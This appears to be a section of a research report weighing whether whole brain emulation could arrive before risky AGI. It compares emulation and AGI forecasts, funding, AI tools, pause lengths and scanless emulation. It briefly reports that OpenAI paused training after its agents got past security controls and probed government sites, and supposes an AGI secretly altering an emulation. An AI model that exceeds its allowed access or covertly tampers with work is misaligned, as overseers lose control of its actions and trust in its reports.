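Leading AI systems have advanced recently with little help from new neuroscience. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* classifies the main innovations in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. It credits neuroscience with about 20 percent of progress on a generous reading of the whole history, 5 percent over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Even some famous links between neuroscience and AI are weak. Researchers developed temporal-difference learning, a way of learning from predictions of reward, nearly a decade before experiments connected it to dopamine.

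AI companies have also had access to brain data. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes the company's work with Harvard to map human brain tissue. Google could use an insight from its own maps without waiting for a leak.

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, about 3 percent, by the investment's share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, about 7 percent:

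0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The number of years until AGI cancels out of the estimate because a longer wait makes the investment a smaller share of all the neuroscience done before AGI, but also leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to. The memo's low and high estimates of how much sooner AGI would arrive are 0.2 and 4 days.

These inputs are rough. The calculation appears in the memo's appendices, and the author says in the LessWrong version that Claude mostly wrote them. The memo gives inconsistent figures for neuroscience spending, from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year, depending partly on what it counts. Using that range in the formula gives 0.3 to 2.2 days, so the inconsistency doesn't change the conclusion much.

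A bigger weakness is that the memo uses past progress to predict the value of future discoveries. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that AI has taken little from neuroscience because neuroscience hasn't got very far. The memo partly allows for this with a second calculation, which assumes a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. This raises neuroscience's share of progress to 10 percent and the result to about 2.6 days.

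An average of 0.8 days could also mean a 1 in 2,300 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years. This is closer to the fear of those who oppose emulation research, who worry more about a rare breakthrough than about steady, small improvements.

The estimate also covers only a modest investment. The memo puts the cost of scanning one human brain with electron microscopes at around $100 billion, and its formula implies that spending this much would speed up AI by more than two years. That figure is probably far too high, because most of the money would pay for microscopes and tracing, which would give AI developers little insight into how brains learn. But a programme big enough to produce an emulation could still speed up AI by much more than a day.

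The spillover would matter most if AI built from scratch stalled or governments banned it. Emulation researchers would then have more time to succeed, but their partial emulations could also give AI developers a new way to make progress. A ban that exempted emulation research would have to keep those partial emulations away from AI developers until the project finished.

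## Whether emulations could arrive before risky AGI

Emulations can make the arrival of AGI safer only if they come first, or at least before AI becomes too powerful to control. There are now enough forecasts of both technologies to compare the dates.

### Forecasts for human emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made the most explicit forecast. He generated 100,000 random scenarios, in each of which emulation arrives once the slowest of its requirements is ready:

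T = max(T hardware, T scanning, T neuroscience).

He chose the inputs as follows:

- For hardware, he drew a level of detail, centred on models of neurons' detailed electrical activity, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He then extended past trends in the price of computing, with an eventual slowdown, until the budget could buy a powerful enough machine.
- For scanning, he assumed that large-scale work would begin at some point in the next 30 years and take about a decade, give or take a decade.
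- For neuroscience, he used the same starting date with a much wider spread (a standard deviation of 30 years), because he thought this part the hardest to estimate.

Suppose work starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, the neuroscience takes 25 and the hardware is ready in 2050. Emulation then arrives in 2055, when the neuroscience is finished.

Among the scenarios in which emulation arrives at all, the median arrival date is 2064, and the middle half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Emulation arrives before 2040 in only 2.4 percent of these scenarios. With a different set of data on computer prices, the median moves to 2059 and the chance of arrival before 2040 rises to 10 percent. Sandberg advises readers to take these results with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

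Twelve years later, some of his guesses look too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of his scenarios. The LessWrong memo's design, which has about the level of detail he centred on, would need roughly 40,000 existing chips without deleting any synapses. Renting them for a year would cost about $700 million, which is within his range of budgets. But nobody seems to have begun scanning on the scale he had in mind. If the starting date is now equally likely to fall anywhere between 2026 and 2044, its median moves from 2029 to 2035. He also put no limit on what a project could spend on scanning, which would cost billions of dollars even on optimistic assumptions.

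Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, points out that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation depends on. In a model where the slowest requirement sets the date, adding a missing requirement can move the date later but not earlier.

In the scenario Eth and colleagues considered most likely in 2013, an emulation with a person's thoughts, feelings, memories and skills intact arrives by 2063, but they attached no probabilities to dates. *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a small play-money prediction market, gives a 38 percent chance. A commenter there links to the 2013 paper as his own work and writes that he has become a lot more pessimistic about emulation before AGI.

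Schons gives budgets and timelines that he calls optimistic, based on conversations with experts and technology trends. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. His budget for the human emulation looks low even by his own figures, since he puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion.

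By October 2025, 173 people had answered the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) on the forecasting website Metaculus. Their combined estimate was November 2073.

| Forecast | Made in | Method | Date for a human emulation | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and colleagues | 2013 | Four scenarios | By 2063 in the likeliest scenario | A specific person |
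| Sandberg | 2014 | 100,000 random scenarios | Median 2064, if ever | A model of one scanned brain |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Combined public forecasts | November 2073 | A whole human brain |
| Schons | 2026 | Expert conversations and trends | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human brain |

The earliest date in the table is therefore for the emulation that would help least. Schons considers copying a specific person a further, more speculative step. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* even takes his forecast to be for a frozen emulation, though Schons thinks a viable emulation must include plasticity.

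### Forecasts for AGI

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, is among the forecasters who expect the fastest AI progress. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

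The group's August update is slightly faster and adds a new method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

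or until about May 2028. The present uplift is hard to measure. According to the AI Futures Project, a study by the evaluation group METR found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, while staff at the AI company Anthropic reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 would delay the result by only a year. If the excess also took 10 months to double instead of 5, the date would move to early 2032, still well before any of the dates for human emulation.

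An automated coder is not yet AGI, and the group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus has a more direct forecast for general AI. In July 2026, the forecast date for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later forecasts. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

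The last column of the next table shows how likely an emulation is by each date, according to Sandberg's model. The figure for 2050 is interpolated between his results for 2040 and 2053.

| AGI forecast | Milestone | Median date | Chance of an emulation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Very low |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Under 2.4% |
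| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Demanding form of AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Roughly 20% |

On both views, the median forecast for AGI is earlier than the one for emulation. On the fast view the forecasts hardly overlap, because AGI would arrive at about the time Schons expects a good fly emulation. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1 percent chance of being the first human-level digital intelligence. To count, the emulated human must be viable, which includes being "functioning, lasting, sane".

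The slow view leaves much more room. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI before 2050, 40 percent between 2050 and 2100, and 20 percent later or never. Sandberg's model gives emulation about 20, 70 and 10 percent for the same periods, assuming it ever arrives. If the two dates are independent, emulation comes first in about

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.4 = 40 percent

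of cases, counting half of those in which both arrive between 2050 and 2100.

That estimate is generous because it assumes emulation is possible and counts any working emulation, even one that can't learn. Dangerous AI might also appear before any system meets the institute's demanding definition. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, someone who holds the slow view has reason to treat emulation as a serious possibility.

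### What more money could do

Emulation is a tiny field, so extra funding might seem able to make emulations arrive before risky AGI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. The memo puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At that rate, the field would take decades to spend a billion dollars.

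The field couldn't spend the money that quickly, because researchers need years of practical training and new laboratories take time to build. By the memo's estimate, scanning one human brain in a year would require 1,500 to 4,000 people at the peak, including those making the microscopes. That is at least three times the number now working on emulation. If the workforce doubled every two years, it would reach 4,000 in 2032, about when Metaculus forecasters expect AGI. These people would also need to know what to scan for.

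Some of the early work is cheap. Schons thinks an organised effort to record and scan whole insect or young fish brains could produce the first accurate small emulations for about $100 million. The existing zebrafish project has cost over $10 million since 2019. But his dates for mouse and human emulations depend on success with small brains, which funding can't guarantee.

The memo's author expects almost no benefit from extra funding if AGI is less than five years away. He concedes that AI-scale spending of hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doubts anyone will provide it before AGI. On the slow view, smaller sums could matter. If they brought Schons's date forward by five years, a generic emulation would arrive in about 2043, and researchers would have seven years to learn how to copy a specific person before the experts' median date for AGI.

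### What AI tools could speed up

AI has already made it much cheaper to trace neurons through brain images, and may soon do the same for other parts of the work. The overall gain depends on what it can't speed up. If a share s of the work stays at its present pace and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Suppose AI makes 60 percent of the work 100 times faster. The project then goes only about 2.5 times faster, because the other 40 percent still takes as long as before. Schons's human emulation, about 22 years away if he means 2048, would take 9 years and arrive in 2035. To have it by October 2032, the part that AI couldn't speed up would have to be no more than about a quarter of the total, even if the tools were available today.

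Schons doubts that gains in some steps will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast it can go. Researchers might also find that a model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, which would add work that no tracing software could remove. His dates already assume that AI will do nearly all the proofreading, so PATHFINDER and similar tools are not a reason to expect emulation sooner than those dates.

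A tool that made most of neuroscience 100 times faster would itself be close to AGI. Narrower tools could help emulation without bringing AGI nearer, but they are less likely to close a gap of 16 years.

### How long a pause would have to last

Governments or companies could also change the order by holding AI back. Suppose a pause began just before October 2032 and had to last until the first human emulation. The table shows how likely the pause would be to last that long if its chance of collapsing were the same every year.

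| Emulation forecast | Years of pause | 2% chance of collapse a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, taken as 2048 | 16 | 72% | 44% | 19% |
| Sandberg, 2064 | 32 | 52% | 19% | 3% |
| Metaculus, 2073 | 41 | 44% | 12% | 1% |

The pauses of 2026 were far shorter. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause after its agents got past security controls. It will resume once it is confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). These pauses show that a leading company will stop for a specific safety problem. But two weeks is about a four-hundredth of 16 years, and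 a company that pauses to fix a problem has no reason to stay paused until someone has emulated a brain.

Some industry leaders want AI to develop more slowly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for coordination on the pace of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself. But slowing down is a weaker commitment than halting, and President Trump vowed the same month never to "stifle" AI. A 16-year pause would have to continue under several successive governments in every country able to build AGI.

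The AI Futures Project has published a more ambitious plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor reports that under the plan, the United States and China would cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him. Even if everyone followed the plan, 2040 would be earlier than most forecast dates for emulation. Sandberg's model gives a 2.4 percent chance of emulation by then, or 10 percent with his alternative data.

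A pause on AGI would also have to let emulation research continue, including its use of AI. If the rules also stopped work on tracing software and biological models, emulation would slow down and the pause would need to last even longer.

### If AGI comes first

AGI might itself make emulation possible. The memo estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and did all the thinking and data processing. The remaining time would be spent on three physical steps, which mostly have to happen in order.

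| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Testing an emulation of a mouse | 2–4 months | A failed test means scanning again, which takes weeks to months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue chemically takes several weeks |

These add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about 6 months if everything works the first time, and says the process could easily take more than 12. Its opening summary more cautiously suggests "several years". The longer estimate seems reasonable if some mouse tests fail, or if developers want to try the method on monkeys before killing a volunteer.

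Spending more money would speed up only some of this work. A scan that takes 16,000 microscopes a year would take 64,000 microscopes three months, at a cost of $11 billion to $16 billion in present prices. But more microscopes would not make neurons mature sooner or fixatives work faster. AGI might replace many experiments on neurons with molecular simulations, though it would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results. With present methods, simulating a measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making it in the laboratory. Nobody knows how many measurements the update rules require. According to the memo, a million laboratory measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

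Testing for slow changes would take longest. An emulated mouse might live through a year in a few weeks, but the living mice it has to match would need the full year.

Forecasters seem to think emulation would take much longer than the memo suggests. In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast for *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* was 1.5 percent. Only 49 people had contributed, and their forecasts may allow for the possibility that nobody tries, whereas the memo is about what a determined and well-funded effort could do.

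An emulation built this way would arrive too late to help with the first AGI. It could still help before superintelligence if people held AI at roughly human level for long enough. A delay until 2040 would then look more useful. If AGI arrived in 2032 and people stopped it from improving much further, they would have about eight years for a project that, according to the memo, might take one or two. They would also have to trust the AGI's work, since it could alter an emulation in ways they might not notice.

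The memo's author regards a pause at this stage as the best case for emulation, but still finds little value in paying for the research now. He estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by only 0.3 months, or about nine days, because AGI would redo most of the work. Those days matter only if the pause would otherwise collapse during them. If emulation takes T months and arrives Δ months sooner, the chance of this is at most about

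Δ / (e × T) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 percent,

where e is the mathematical constant. He lowers this to 0.3 percent because the pause is unlikely to be of exactly the length that makes the money most useful. He then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10 percent chance that countries agree on a pause if they are, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. Multiplying these together gives

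0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points

of risk removed for $100 million.

This calculation depends heavily on when the pause begins. If governments stopped AI before AGI, no AGI would be available to redo the early work, and money spent now could save years. If emulation then took 16 years and earlier funding had brought it forward by two, the chance that those two years made the difference would be as high as 4 percent. But the pause would have to last well over a decade, and the memo's 10 percent chance of an agreement might be too high for one that long.

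### Emulation without a scan

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, an online essay, proposes avoiding the brain scan by simulating a person's development from the beginning. It argues that a useful emulation has to learn, so its developers must already know how neurons change and form connections in adults, and that simulating how a brain first grows might not be much harder. The essay calls the idea very speculative, and its author claims no expertise.

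Developers would start by simulating chemistry, then build models of proteins, the structures inside cells, whole cells and eventually a brain. At each stage they would check the simulation against experiments, then train a model to imitate it with less computation and use that model in the next stage. The author expects this to need less data than fitting a brain model directly, because millions of identical parts would share the same few parameters. The work would begin with roundworms and gradually move to larger animals, partly to avoid creating simulated beings that suffer.

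This would remove the most expensive physical step, but it would make the project rely even more on the poorly understood update rules. It would also produce a new person instead of a copy of someone known. Nobody could choose that person for their character, so the proposal gives up much of what makes emulation attractive for safety. The proposal also isn't whole brain emulation as this report defines it.

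The simulated person would also have to grow up. Twenty years of childhood and education would take four calendar years at 5 times human speed. At the memo's price for an ordinary emulation, that would cost about $1.4 billion, and simulating how cells grow and move would raise the cost further. Someone would need to provide a realistic body and upbringing, and mistakes might not show until years later.

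The author doesn't expect people to finish such a project before others build superintelligence. Finishing first would need a long pause in AI development, or a short one during which human-level AGI did the engineering, which the author calls "a far shot". A commenter adds that a general pause would also stop the successors of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and the proposal depends on such models. The author replies that the pause should apply only to general-purpose language models above a certain capability level.
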